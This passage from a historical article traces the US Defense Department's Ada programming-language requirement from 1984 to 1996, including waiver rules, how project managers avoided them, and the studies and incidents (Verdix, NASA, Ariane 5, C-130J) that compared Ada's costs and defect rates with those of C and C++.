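GAO consulted eight experts, including Jean Ichbiah, Ada's chief designer. Six of the seven who commented on real-time systems agreed there was a problem. Four of those six thought better compilers would produce faster programs, and the other two believed Ada's tasks would never be efficient enough for the most demanding systems.

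The Defense Department accepted most of GAO's findings but said the report was too critical of Ada. The department blamed most of the difficulties on particular compilers, and cited the Army's Hellfire missile, then in full-scale development, as evidence that Ada could work under tight limits on time and memory. The Software Engineering Institute also found the report too critical, and said the wording of Congress's request seemed to have prejudiced GAO.

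Whether the compiler or the language was at fault made little difference to a manager whose program ran too slowly in 1988, but it mattered more for the policy. Compilers usually improve with time, so if they were at fault, the department could reasonably keep the rule and wait. A flaw in the language would last until the next version of the standard. Both sides were partly right. By 1992 Hefley and colleagues reported that Ada compilers had been shown to be as efficient as those for other languages. But the designers of the next version of Ada were also changing the language to improve its real-time features, as GAO had suggested might be necessary.

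GAO recommended that the department collect data on whether Ada was meeting its goals, keep a complete list of projects, and set up an independent committee of experts to advise the secretary of defense. The department agreed to the first two but thought its existing Ada officials could do the committee's job. GAO later marked the recommendation for a complete list as closed without action.

### Congress makes Ada the law

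On 5 November 1990, about 20 months after GAO's report, the requirement became law as part of the U.S. Congress' *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1991* (1990). Section 8092, a single sentence, applied to missile and payroll software alike. From June 1991, "all Department of Defense software shall be written in the programming language Ada," where this was cost effective, unless an official chosen by the secretary of defense granted a special exemption.

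The appropriations committees included an explanation with the provision, which Feldman (1990) posted for other Ada users in *Legislative Mandate for Ada*. The committees thought the department was still using too many other languages, so the cost benefits of Ada were "being substantially delayed." They wanted to remove any doubt that the department would move fully to Ada, especially in systems other than weapons. They also expected the law to encourage training and the reuse of existing code.

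Much of the explanation described how Ada should save money, such as by catching errors in programs too large for people to check by hand, but it cited no measured savings. In 1989, GAO had told the House subcommittee on defense that the department had not shown that Ada reduced costs. The committees assumed the savings were real but delayed, though the evidence at the time could not show whether there were any. Feldman, who taught programming and supported Ada, guessed from the technical detail that an Ada enthusiast had drafted the text.

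The committees did not want the department to disrupt weapons that were well into development, and they exempted projects that used one particular signal processor.

Readers soon noticed that "where cost effective" could weaken the law considerably. In a reply to Feldman, Charles Sampson pointed out two possible loopholes. A manager who decided Ada was not cost effective might not need an exemption, and a manager for whom it was cost effective could still ask for an exemption. Sampson assumed Congress meant that an official must confirm any claim that Ada would cost too much. George Harrison, a computer science professor who favored the law, joked that a manager could call Ada too expensive because the Fortran programmers would claim disability.

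To decide what was cost effective, managers also had to estimate costs over the software's whole life. They had little data for such estimates, and contracts gave them little reason to make them. According to a survey that Hefley and colleagues cite, lowest development cost was still the main factor in winning defense contracts in the early 1990s. Contractors believed the department would not pay more at the start to save money later.

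The department had changed its own rules again before the law took effect. Brown (1997), a defense official, recalls that the department canceled Directive 3405.2 on 23 February 1991 and replaced it with Instruction 5000.2, a general set of rules for buying weapons and other systems. The new instruction kept Ada as the only language for new defense systems and major upgrades. Directive 3405.1 remained in force for everything else.

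On 24 June 1991, three weeks after the law took effect, the Office of the Secretary of Defense told the services in a short memo that the law reinforced existing policy and that more guidance would follow. The Army and the Air Force did not change the scope of their rules, since they already required Ada for both weapons and information systems.

The law made the most difference in the Navy, which on the same day extended its Ada requirement to information systems. All three services now agreed on which software the requirement covered, more than four years after Directive 3405.1. GAO found that they still disagreed about how much code a project could write in another language before needing a waiver.

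## 1984 to 1996: how the requirement was enforced and evaded

### What a waiver request involved

Each service granted its own waivers from the Ada requirement, but Directive 3405.1 set minimum contents for every request. According to the text reprinted in *Transition to Ada* (Ward, 1994), a manager had to supply a full justification and analyses of the software's lifetime costs and of the technical and schedule risks.

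Getting a waiver could take a lot of work under the Air Force's rules of August 1990. Doug Gray, a lieutenant who had handled the paperwork for about two years, posted the rules for other Ada users in *AF Ada waivers* (dgray, 1992). Suppose an air base wanted to use C for a new system to track spare parts. Its staff had to show that C was the cheapest and most beneficial choice for the Air Force over the system's whole life, which they had to assume was ten years if they didn't know. They had to estimate the cost of developing the system, maintaining it, training people to use it, and eventually replacing it. They also had to cover performance, risk, and how easily other projects could reuse the code, and attach a statement from the organization that would maintain it.

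The waiver request then went from the unit through the base and the major command to Air Force headquarters. The headquarters office for computer systems consulted other offices and made a recommendation, but only the acquisition office under an assistant secretary could approve the waiver. If a contractor was going to write the software, the approval had to arrive before the Air Force sent out its final request for proposals.

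The Army's rules of July 1990, which Ward also reprints, were similar. Any level of the chain, including a program executive officer, could deny a waiver, but only the Army's director of information systems could approve one. If a team had already built a prototype in another language, the money it had spent did not count as a reason to continue.

The Air Force offered a shorter route called an exception, which took a few pages and could be approved by the headquarters computer office. Several categories of project qualified, such as mainly Ada programs that needed another language for one special routine. Small projects could also qualify if Ada was not feasible or cost effective. Gray advised people to apply for an exception if they could, partly because the Air Force had approved no waivers as of about May 1992. He presumably meant under the 1990 rules, since the Air Force had approved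 some in the 1980s.

Waivers were handled separately from milestone reviews, so a review board might approve a schedule that assumed C while the waiver request was still pending in another office. If the request was then denied, the manager would have to replan the work. The Air Force avoided this for some modifications costing more than $10 million by sending the waiver request to headquarters with the rest of the program's paperwork.

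### How many projects asked

GAO collected the early figures for its 1989 review. The Army and Air Force figures cover major programs, and the Navy figures cover software for commercially available computers.

| Service and period | Requests | Approved | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1984 to 1987 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Army, 1984 to 1987 | 10 | 4 | 6 not approved |
| Navy, 1985 to 1987 | 43 | 23 | 2 denied, 1 returned for more information, 17 pending |

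The Navy's figures show that by 15 July 1988 it had approved 23 of the 25 requests it had decided. But 17 requests, or 40 percent of the total, had been waiting for at least six months.

The National Research Council learned in its 1996 review that the services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, 3 by the Army and 14 each by the Navy and the Air Force. In the 1980s the services had approved 32 of the requests that GAO counted, even though the requirement then covered less software and was not yet law. Some decline made sense because Ada compilers had become much better and more common, which left fewer projects with a good reason to avoid the language.

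However, many projects were still using other languages. The council cited a survey of the department's mission-critical software in 1994, which gave these shares for code in conventional high-order languages:

| Language | Share of code |
|---|---|
| Ada | 33% |
| Other approved languages | 37% |
| C | 22% |
| C++ | 3% |

Ada made up about a third of the code written in conventional high-order languages, and those languages accounted for 79 percent of all mission-critical software, so Ada's share of the total was about 26 percent. The department had nearly 50 million lines of mission-critical Ada code and an estimated 33 million lines of C.

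The council concluded that most projects using other languages had never asked for permission. It reasoned that officials granted most requests, so 31 waivers implied few requests. Yet two-thirds of the weapons code in these languages was not in Ada, and new software in another language generally needed a waiver. If managers had followed the rule, the services should have granted many more than a few waivers a year for weapons alone.

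This is good evidence that evasion was widespread, but we can't tell from it how many projects broke the rule. The survey counted all the code in use in 1994, including programs written before the requirement, which their owners could keep maintaining in an older approved language. Those programs probably explain much of the 37 percent. Products that contractors maintained themselves were also exempt. One waiver could cover a system with a million lines of code, and the count of 31 waivers leaves out those from before 1992. It may also leave out the Air Force's exceptions and similar ones in the Navy.

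The C code is harder to explain in this way. The directive let older systems keep their language only if the department had authorized it, and C was never on the approved list. So a project using C needed a waiver or an exception, unless the software was outside the rules, for example because its supplier maintained it. The council also heard more direct evidence from defense staff, and concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver policy.

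### Why managers did not ask

Many project managers feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them. Defense staff told the council that waivers were hard to defend, although officials granted most requests. Managers may not have known the approval rate. Even Gray, whose job included dealing with waivers, thought the Air Force had approved none.

Requesting a waiver meant weeks of analysis, attention from very senior officials and possibly a refusal. A manager who used C without asking avoided all of this and faced little risk. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the policy, firmly supported the Ada requirement. But neither he nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver, according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges*. The 1990 law set no penalty. The Ada Joint Program Office's voluntary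 list covered projects that used Ada, so it could not be used to find those that had avoided it.

Some supervisors openly planned to use other languages. In late 1992 a Navy employee reported that his supervisor had heard the Navy would soon cancel the effect of the Ada law. The supervisor was already using the rumor to require C, and colleagues were trying to write contract standards around it. In *Navy Counters Ada Mandate?* (Colket, 1992), the Navy's deputy director at the program office replied that the rumor was false. He explained the rules and gave telephone numbers for more information but mentioned no consequences for the supervisor.

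The people reviewing requests often knew too little about software to judge them. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the department lacked proper careers for software specialists and had long ignored the problem. It doubted that the department could ever end its shortage of specialists and advised it to "plan how best to live with it." Cutbacks in the early 1990s appear to have pushed many of the remaining experts into industry. The council thought that officials who don't understand software tend to fall back on a narrow reading of the rules. A request that depended on the details of a system's design could therefore be hard to win on its merits.

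GAO reported in 1991 that some services required a waiver for any new code in another language, while others required one only above a certain percentage. For tasks that had to run very fast, the Army allowed machine-level code without a waiver up to 15 percent of the amount of Ada code or 10,000 lines, whichever was less.

The Army, Navy and Air Force all required major upgrades to be in Ada and set the threshold at one-third of the code, but they measured it differently. The Air Force counted changes made at one time, while the Army counted changes over the system's whole life. The Navy's June 1991 policy, quoted in DePriest's *Navy's Ada Policy* (1991), applied the threshold to the smallest part of the software that a contractor delivered separately.

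Suppose a COBOL system has three such parts of 40,000 lines each. Its programmers rewrite 20,000 lines of one part in 1991 and 25,000 lines of another in 1994, both times in COBOL. Neither upgrade reaches a third of the system's 120,000 lines, so the Air Force would not require a waiver. The Army would require one for the second upgrade, because it brings the total rewritten to 45,000 lines. The Navy would require one for the first, because it changes half of one part.

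The services admitted that the department's waiver policy was open to interpretation, and a working group drafted a common version in 1991. In April 1992, Assistant Secretary of Defense Duane Andrews issued clearer guidance. According to Colket, officials were to presume that Ada was cost effective for all new software and for changes to more than a third of a "functional component." This gave the services a common starting point, but managers who wanted another language had to overcome that presumption.

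Managers also tended to make a single decision about Ada for a whole system. The council gave the example of a project with a new flight program, a simulator based on existing C code, and a ground test system that combined new and old parts in several languages. Ada might suit the flight program, while C would be the obvious choice for the simulator. In practice, the policy encouraged the manager to either write everything in Ada or seek a waiver for everything. The directive did allow a waiver for a single subsystem, but separate requests meant more paperwork.

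### Calling it off-the-shelf

Managers could also avoid a waiver by describing their software as commercial off-the-shelf. In August 1994 Paige and another senior official, Noel Longuemare, told the services to buy such software whenever it met their needs. Anything the department had to develop itself still had to be written in Ada. Gregory Aharonian, a frequent critic of the policy, pointed out in *Paige's How To Get An Automatic Ada Waiver memo* (1994) that the officials had not defined "off-the-shelf." A contractor could buy ready-made C libraries for graphics, databases and communications and write relatively little code to connect them. Aharonian thought the contractor could then get a waiver for the connecting code by citing Rational, the leading Ada vendor, which had argued in its own literature that, with its tools, C++ was as cost effective as Ada over a program's life. He doubted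 that the department would publicly dispute this.

Robert Eachus replied that the department did have a definition, which covered existing software that its vendor supported. But Richard Riehle, of the company AdaWorks, had seen several Navy sites build large applications with commercial database tools such as dBASE and FoxPro, then call the applications off-the-shelf because the tools were. Robert Dewar, who helped develop an Ada compiler, argued that a program written in dBASE is still a program, even if the dBASE compiler was bought in a shop. The Navy would still have to pay to maintain those applications for years.

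Fred McCall, another participant, disagreed that Ada was easy to avoid. In his experience, defense projects had to use it even when another language made more sense. These are a few people's recollections from an online discussion, and they do not necessarily conflict. The council thought the services had applied the policy unevenly, so Riehle and McCall may have worked with different offices.

### Ada where it did not fit

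Some managers also used Ada when it was not cost effective because they were afraid to ask for a waiver. The council found that a narrow reading of the policy had led to a number of poor decisions to use Ada. For example, projects often rejected tools for building windows and menus only because the tools did not generate Ada or had not been written in it. Several people who briefed the council wrongly believed that a commercial product had to be written in Ada before an Ada program could use it. The product needed only an interface that Ada code could call.

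The Army chose Ada for its SIDPERS-3 personnel system without good evidence. In September 1989 a Defense Department committee that reviewed large information systems questioned whether SIDPERS-3 was the Army's best option. GAO's *Army Automation* (1990) found that the Army had not properly addressed the committee's concerns, including the use of Ada. An Army study had concluded that Ada was the most efficient, effective and economical choice, but it had no empirical data on Ada's costs or benefits. The Army's cost estimate for the system also left out about $102 million in hardware.

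The committee still let the work continue, and in fiscal year 1990 the Army paid a contractor about $6 million for more design and programming. GAO recommended that the secretary of defense direct the Army to stop funding the system.

Nobody had the data to compare Ada with an alternative for SIDPERS-3, so it is unclear whether Ada was the wrong choice. The policy made it easy to avoid that comparison, because the Army needed a life-cycle analysis only if it wanted another language, such as COBOL. The committee could question the choice, but a different office was responsible for waivers.

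In 1991 the Air Force commissioned a study, *Ada and C++* (Mosemann, 1991), to find out when a waiver would be justified for a whole class of software. According to Ward, the people who started the study favored C++, but it found no class of systems for which C++ would be more cost effective. Reviewers could then cite this general finding against C++ even when an individual project might have had good reasons to use it.

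### Whether stricter enforcement would have worked

The Pentagon could fairly easily have found the projects that used other languages without requesting a waiver. It could have required every project to report its languages and then checked the code it received. It could also have held up a project's next milestone until the manager either used Ada or requested a waiver. None of these steps would have required much knowledge of software.

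The council thought the services could handle the few waiver requests they received but lacked the expertise to assess the number that full compliance would bring. The Navy's backlog supports this, since 17 of its 43 requests over three years were still undecided. Nevertheless, in late 1992 the Navy was planning to require waivers regardless of a system's size or cost. Its June 1991 rules had exempted some small projects, such as those at a single site that cost less than $50,000 to develop.

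If overloaded reviewers had approved almost everything, managers would have done more paperwork and used the same languages as before. If they had refused almost everything, Ada's share would have risen, but more projects would have used it only to satisfy the policy. The council noted that successful Ada projects had usually chosen the language on technical and economic grounds. Choosing it only to comply did not guarantee success.

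One alternative was to let people closer to each project decide. The council favored this, along with positive incentives to use Ada, and thought waivers could work reasonably well where both developers and managers understood software. But program managers had reasons to put the current year's budget ahead of later maintenance, so local decisions would have needed reviewers who understood the software and did not report to those managers. The department was short of such reviewers, although it could have concentrated them on the largest and most dangerous systems.

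Some programs also wrote Ada into individual contracts. In a reply to Marshall (1996), in *How Strict is DOD Ada Requirement?*, an Air Force captain quoted the request for proposals for 33 GPS navigation satellites, a purchase worth many billions of dollars. The Pentagon was then trying to remove military standards from its contracts, and the request listed only five compliance documents apart from specifications for how the satellites would connect to other systems. One of the five was the Ada standard, and others covered matters such as electromagnetic interference and radioactive materials. The contract would require the winning company to follow the standard, but this depended on a program office willing to ask for it.

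By 1996, even the legal basis for stricter enforcement was uncertain. In July, lawyers at the Air Force Materiel Command advised that the law still required Ada where it was cost effective, according to a memo posted by Garlington (1996) in *AFMC Position on Ada Law*. They reversed this advice less than three weeks later. Congress had put the requirement in annual appropriations acts, and the lawyers now thought it applied only in the years when those acts included it. Garlington also posted a notice in which the program office's information service passed on a request to remove or destroy copies of the July memo. The department's directive still required Ada, but it left enforcement to the military services, which had granted the waivers and overlooked the projects that never asked for one.

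## 1985 to 1996: whether Ada software was safer or cheaper

Managers who avoided Ada were often breaking the department's rules, but this harmed the department only if Ada software was better. A good test would have had equally skilled teams write the same large program in Ada and in another language, then counted the errors and costs for 20 years. Nobody ran such a test, and researchers instead compared different programs written by different people or asked experts to rate the languages.

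The National Research Council gathered these comparisons for its 1997 review and was unimpressed by their quality. Ada's supporters had collected a lot of data on Ada, but nobody had comparable data on the department's experience with C or C++. Contractors and consultants kept most of the figures private, and the council thought that perhaps only the good projects had reported any.

### One company that used both languages

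The most detailed comparison came from Verdix, a company that sold Ada compilers and related tools. Verdix began writing them in C in 1983, because no good Ada compiler existed yet, and started using Ada in 1986. By the middle of 1991 the products contained about as much Ada as C. Verdix merged with another company in 1994 to form Rational. Zeigler (1995) used Verdix's records of every change to compare the two languages in *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada*.

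Verdix's way of working avoided several common problems with such comparisons. Of the 62 programmers in the study, 60 had written both C and Ada, and they used the same debugger, design methods and tests for both. They also wrote C carefully, working under company rules that banned several error-prone habits and putting more internal checks into their C code than into their Ada code.

| | C | Ada |
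|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, without comments or blank lines | 1.51 million | 1.27 million |
| Development cost per line | $10.52 | $6.62 |
| Corrections per new feature, mostly before release | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Defects found by customers | 1,020 | 122 |
| Customer-found defects per 1,000 lines | 0.68 | 0.10 |

A line of Ada might do less than a line of C, which would make Ada look better than it was. The council therefore compared the languages by feature, meaning an addition that a programmer had recorded in the change log. It calculated that a feature took 94 lines in C and 109 in Ada:

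- **Cost:** a feature cost 94 × $10.50 = $987 in C and 109 × $6.60 = $719 in Ada, so C cost 1.37 times as much.
- **Defects:** a thousand features had about 64 defects in C and 11 in Ada, so C had 5.9 times as many.

The council's line counts appear to be wrong. Both languages keep declarations in separate files from the main code, and Zeigler gave figures for each kind of file. A feature took 32 lines in C's declaration files and 62 in its main files, compared with 40 and 69 for Ada. The council's totals match the sums of these figures, but Zeigler's tables count each feature under only one kind of file, so the council should have averaged them. Dividing all the lines by all the features gives about 57 lines per feature for C and 55 for Ada. On these figures, C cost 1.63 times as much per feature, the ratio Zeigler reported, and had about 7.3 times as many defects.

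Even this calculation may favor Ada. To add one function to an Ada program, a programmer often has to change both the declarations and the main code, and the log may have counted that as two features. Nearly half of the Ada features were in declaration files, compared with less than a fifth of the C features. Leaving those out probably goes too far the other way, because more than half of the lines in Ada's declaration files were working code. But it gives a lower limit for Ada's advantage:

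| Basis of comparison | C's cost as a multiple of Ada's | C's customer-found defects as a multiple of Ada's |
|---|---|---|
| Per line | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Per feature, council's line counts | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Per feature, all features | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| Per feature, main code only | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Ada's advantage on defects is large however the features are counted. Its advantage on cost could be anything from nothing to about 40 percent.

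There are other reasons for caution. Rational made much of its money from Ada tools. Verdix had written the oldest and largest parts of its products in C, and their age and size may have made them harder to keep free of bugs. In the ten most expensive directories for each language, programmers made 0.62 corrections per feature in C and 0.39 in Ada, a smaller gap than in the products as a whole.

Verdix never wrote the same program independently in both languages, but it did replace its C optimizer, the part of a compiler that makes the finished program run faster, with an Ada version. Customers reported 31 bugs in four years of the C optimizer and 10 in four years of the Ada one, although the Ada version was three times as long. However, different people wrote the Ada version to a new design, and a second attempt at a program is often better than the first.

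The council considered the study strong evidence about Verdix but only suggestive evidence about other companies, because Verdix had unusually skilled programmers who rarely left. Zeigler thought less careful companies would benefit even more from Ada, though he was less sure about projects that lasted under a year.

### NASA's satellite software

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had recorded errors and costs since 1976 for satellite flight dynamics programs, such as those that calculate a satellite's orbit. These programs were not embedded in the satellites and did not have to respond in real time, so they differed from most weapons software. NASA had written them in Fortran and began trying Ada in 1985. From 1988 to 1994, Ada programs averaged 2.1 errors per thousand lines and Fortran programs 4.8, according to the National Research Council.

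NASA first found that Ada projects were cheaper because teams reused more of their existing code. Fortran teams then copied the Ada teams' approach to design and, by the council's account, made comparable gains. But *Impact of Ada and object-oriented design in the flight dynamics division* (Waligora, Bailey and Stark, 1995) still reported that Ada cost 40 percent less than Fortran for the same functions. The council explains that Ada has generics, templates that let programmers reuse code with different types of data, while Fortran programmers had to repeat the code.

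*Impact of Ada and Object-Oriented Design in the Flight Dynamics Division*, a short summary of that report from the radio astronomy observatory NRAO, differs slightly from it. The summary lists more reuse but no cost savings for the Fortran projects that adopted the new design approach. It also mentions that the earliest Ada projects ran slowly and went over budget.

NASA's teams adopted Ada and object-oriented design, a way of organizing programs around the things they represent, at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which reduced the errors. In one experiment, NASA had teams develop two flight dynamics systems in parallel, one in Fortran and one in Ada. *System testing of a production Ada (trademark) project* reports that Ada generally made it easier to solve problems found in system tests, but had little effect on how the teams planned and ran the tests. These were qualitative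 observations about a single pair of projects.

NASA's managers had expected to move entirely to Ada within ten years if the trials went well. The trials went well, but *Impact of Ada in the Flight Dynamics Division* (Bailey, Waligora and Stark, 1993) found that the division still wrote 80 percent of its software in Fortran after nearly nine years. The observatory's summary calls this a political failure and describes the staff as lukewarm about Ada.

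### Figures from private databases

The council also printed figures from the consultant Reifer (1996), who kept a private database of 190 recent software projects. These are his figures for weapons and other military software, as reprinted by the National Research Council:

| Type of software | Defects per 1,000 lines: Ada | C | C++ | Cost per line: Ada | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and spacecraft weapons | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | $150 | $175 | No data |
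| Ground-based weapons | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | $80 | $65 | $50 |
| Command and control | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | $75 | $75 | $70 |
| Telecommunications | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | $60 | $50 | $50 |
| Information systems | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | $30 | $25 | $25 |

Ada had the fewest defects in every row, but usually cost more per line. Again, the lines may not be comparable. Another consultant, Jones (1995), estimated that one function point, a unit that measures what a program does for its users, took an average of 71 lines in Ada, 128 in C and 53 in C++.

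With these averages, a function point in a ground-based weapon costs 71 × $80 = $5,680 in Ada, $8,320 in C and $2,650 in C++. Ada is now cheaper than C but still more than twice as expensive as C++. The adjustment also increases Ada's lead over C on defects but removes much of its lead over C++. In military information systems, for example, both Ada and C++ have about 0.21 defects per function point. Ada keeps a clearer lead in software for aircraft and spacecraft weapons.

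These adjusted figures are rough, because Jones's estimates ranged from 60 to 170 lines for C and from 30 to 125 for C++. The council thought this uncertainty was large enough to obscure the differences in cost. It still considered Ada's lower defect rates significant, especially in embedded weapons.

Jones (1994) had also compared languages using a telephone switching system of 1,500 function points. Each function point cost $2,966 in C, $1,760 in Ada and $1,180 in C++. C had 0.29 defects per function point, Ada had 0.17 and C++ had 0.14. But the council noticed that C, which had about 1.7 times Ada's cost and defects, also needed 1.8 times as many lines of code. The cost and defect ratios for C++ followed its line counts in a similar way. Jones's results may therefore show only that some languages need more lines than others. The council couldn't check this without his underlying data.

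### Expert ratings and the Air Force study

In 1985 IBM rated five languages for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was choosing one for a new air traffic control system. Experts scored 48 features in six categories, for a maximum of 100 points. Ada scored 76.6, Pascal 63.3, C 59.5, Jovial 55.5 and Fortran 47.0. In 1991 the Software Engineering Institute used the same method to compare Ada with C++. Ada scored 78.8 and C++ scored 64.0.

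| Category | Maximum | Ada, 1985 | C, 1985 | Ada, 1991 | C++, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability and reliability | 22.6 | 21.5 | 11.6 | 19.1 | 12.6 |
| Efficiency | 16.4 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| Life-cycle cost | 11.3 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Ada's best results were for reliability, but its reliability score fell by 2.4 points between the two studies even though the language had not changed. The scores depended on who did the rating. The gap on life-cycle cost in 1991 was only 0.4 points, too small to mean much. The experts were also judging what the features ought to achieve, and Ada's designers had aimed for many of the same qualities, so a high score was to be expected.

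The 1991 ratings were part of the Air Force study under Lloyd Mosemann that found no class of software that warranted a general waiver to use C++. Mosemann told readers at the start that he did not intend to question the department's commitment to Ada. His team combined several smaller studies, two of which dealt directly with cost.

One of these, by the company CTA, compared 153 Ada projects with 23 C++ projects. In the final round of testing, the Ada projects had one error per thousand lines and the C++ projects had three. Ada programmers wrote more code, 210 lines a month compared with 187, but each line cost more, $65 compared with $55. Mosemann explained that most of the C++ projects were commercial, while the Ada projects usually followed military standards that required extra reviews and documents. This reasonably explains the higher cost, but the extra reviews could also have lowered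 the error rate, in which case Ada itself accounts for less of the difference in errors.

In the other study, the defense contractor TRW estimated that Ada would cut development costs by about 35 percent and maintenance costs by about 70 percent compared with C++, the largest savings anyone claimed for Ada. TRW had experts score the languages on 18 criteria, such as readability and performance, and then fed the scores into a standard cost model. The company did not measure 20 years of maintenance, and Mosemann acknowledged that there was limited life-cycle data for Ada and almost none for C++. TRW expected the savings to shrink after 1994 as C++ matured, to about 10 percent for development and 30 percent for maintenance.

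These studies are also not fully independent of each other. CTA took much of its data from the database of Reifer's company, and the 1991 ratings reused IBM's method and criteria from 1985. If Reifer's records were biased toward Ada, for example because teams with successful Ada projects were more willing to share their data, both his figures and CTA's would be too favorable.

### Whether the language mattered most

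Zeigler thought that design, testing and the skill of programmers and managers affected a project's success more than its programming language did. NASA found larger effects from reusing code, from having colleagues read each other's programs, and from a method called Cleanroom, which tries to prevent errors instead of finding them later, than from the choice of language. The National Research Council cited a cost model in which a good development process could halve the cost of a 300,000-line program and cut the defects in the delivered software by a factor of five.

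Ada may also have helped by changing how programmers worked. The computer scientist Fred Brooks predicted in 1986 that its greatest contribution would be that switching to it made programmers learn modern design methods. If he was right, some of the improvement credited to Ada came from training, and a company could have gotten that part by retraining its C programmers.

Boeing's experience with the 777 airliner is the best evidence against a large effect from the language itself. Boeing chose Ada as its preferred language for commercial aircraft in 1985, for its own reasons. Its suppliers wrote most of the software and used Ada for 60 percent of the 777's systems and 70 percent of the newly developed code. C was the other main language. Leonard Tripp of Boeing told the council that the company had seen no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems found in it.

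Tripp gave no figures and did not say what counted as a problem. The Ada systems may have been larger or more difficult, which would hide any advantage Ada had. Airliner software also has to pass demanding certification, which may have pushed suppliers to take similar care in either language. Still, Boeing had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of a language it had chosen and planned to keep using. The finding suggests that under strict development rules, the choice between Ada and C may matter much less than it did at Verdix.

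### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and exploded less than a minute into its flight. The error began in Ada code. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains what happened:

1. The rocket had two identical navigation units, one active and one as a backup. Engineers had kept their software almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.
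2. One routine aligned the units before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds, because on Ariane 4 this had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown.
3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. As a result, one of the routine's values grew too large to convert into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be higher than 32,767.
4. The failed conversion raised an exception. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception, so the backup unit did.
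5. The active unit was running the same software, and shut down a fraction of a second later.
6. The main computer mistook the active unit's error report for flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned too sharply and broke apart.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values could never get that large, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. The extra work that checks would add for the computer therefore affected a safety decision. But nobody had tested the assumption about the values against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. A simulation on the ground would have revealed the problem.

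The shutdown rule made sense for a random hardware fault, since the other unit would probably still be working, but not for a design error that both units shared. The inquiry board thought the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. The European Space Agency decided that the units should no longer shut down their processors after a fault, and that the alignment routine should stop after lift-off, according to its *Ariane 501* (1996).

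Detecting the error made things worse here. If the program had stored a meaningless number and carried on, the rocket might well have survived, because nothing in flight needed the result. In most of a rocket's software, though, an undetected wrong answer would be at least as dangerous as a shutdown. The accident shows why a language requirement can't replace requirements for testing and safe error handling. A team using C could have written the same shutdown rule and skipped the same test, so the accident is not much evidence about which language leads to fewer defects.

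### Later evidence from a transport plane

Better data on Ada and C in aircraft came from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport plane. The UK Ministry of Defence was buying it and commissioned an independent assessment of its safety-critical software, according to Granville and Harrison (1998). The assessors used static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, published the numbers of anomalies that assessors had found in military aircraft software:

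| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 | 12.5 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 |
| SPARK, the restricted form of Ada | 4 | Not given | Not given |

Software tools had automatically generated the best C and Ada programs. Only about 1 percent of all anomalies had safety implications. German still recommended a safe subset of Ada for safety-critical software and advised against C.

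Daniels, who had analyzed some of the C-130J's software, urged caution about these figures in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014). The anomalies ranged from dangerous errors to spelling mistakes in the documentation. There was only one SPARK program, and its developers had also used mathematical proof to check it against a detailed specification. The C programs varied greatly, and the best had a lower anomaly rate than the average Ada program. In the worst C program, the code did not match the design and the design did not match the requirements, and Lockheed canceled the supplier's contract. It seems unlikely that this supplier would have written good software in Ada.

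Even so, Daniels thought the average Ada program on the C-130J clearly had far fewer defects than the average C program, and the SPARK program fewer still. In a later online discussion he called the published analysis flawed, because the assessors had examined most of the code before its developers had tested it. Testing might have removed many of the C errors and narrowed the gap. Another participant asked whether the SPARK programmers had simply been better. Hills (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, noted that teachers usually present Ada as part of engineering reliable systems and C as ordinary programming. He expected C's defect rate to move toward Ada's if C programmers had the same training, but did not know how far.

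### What Ada cost at first and over its life

The first projects to use Ada usually cost more because teams had to buy immature compilers, train programmers, and build connections to databases and other software that did not yet support the language. In the data Mosemann collected, programmers on a company's first Ada project wrote 152 lines a month, compared with an average of 183 across all languages. Companies needed three to five projects, or about two years, to use Ada well, and had to spend about $10,000 per person on tools, equipment and training.

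Much of this would have come with learning any new language. Programmers on first C++ projects wrote 161 lines a month, only slightly more than on first Ada projects. But early problems with Ada's tools made the change harder. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted the Pentagon to end the requirement, told the National Research Council that its members had benefited greatly from Ada and had made fewer errors with it. It added that some projects had suffered because Ada tools were unreliable or late, or because Ada was hard to connect to software in other languages. Boeing found that it had underestimated the need for retraining.

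Ada also moved spending to earlier in a project. GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989) cites a 1987 conference study that found teams using Ada spent more effort on requirements and design and less on writing and testing code. An Ada project could therefore appear behind schedule at its halfway point even if its total cost would be the same.

Ada's advantage may have been greatest on large systems. Costs usually rise faster than a program's size, because more people have to coordinate their work. In a standard model for embedded software, effort rises with size to the power of 1.2, so doubling a program's length multiplies the work by about 2.3. According to the National Research Council, the research organization MITRE found in 1992 that effort on large Ada projects rose roughly in proportion to size. On large projects in other languages,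 it rose even faster than in the model. The difference was clearest above about 100,000 instructions, a size that many weapons programs exceeded.

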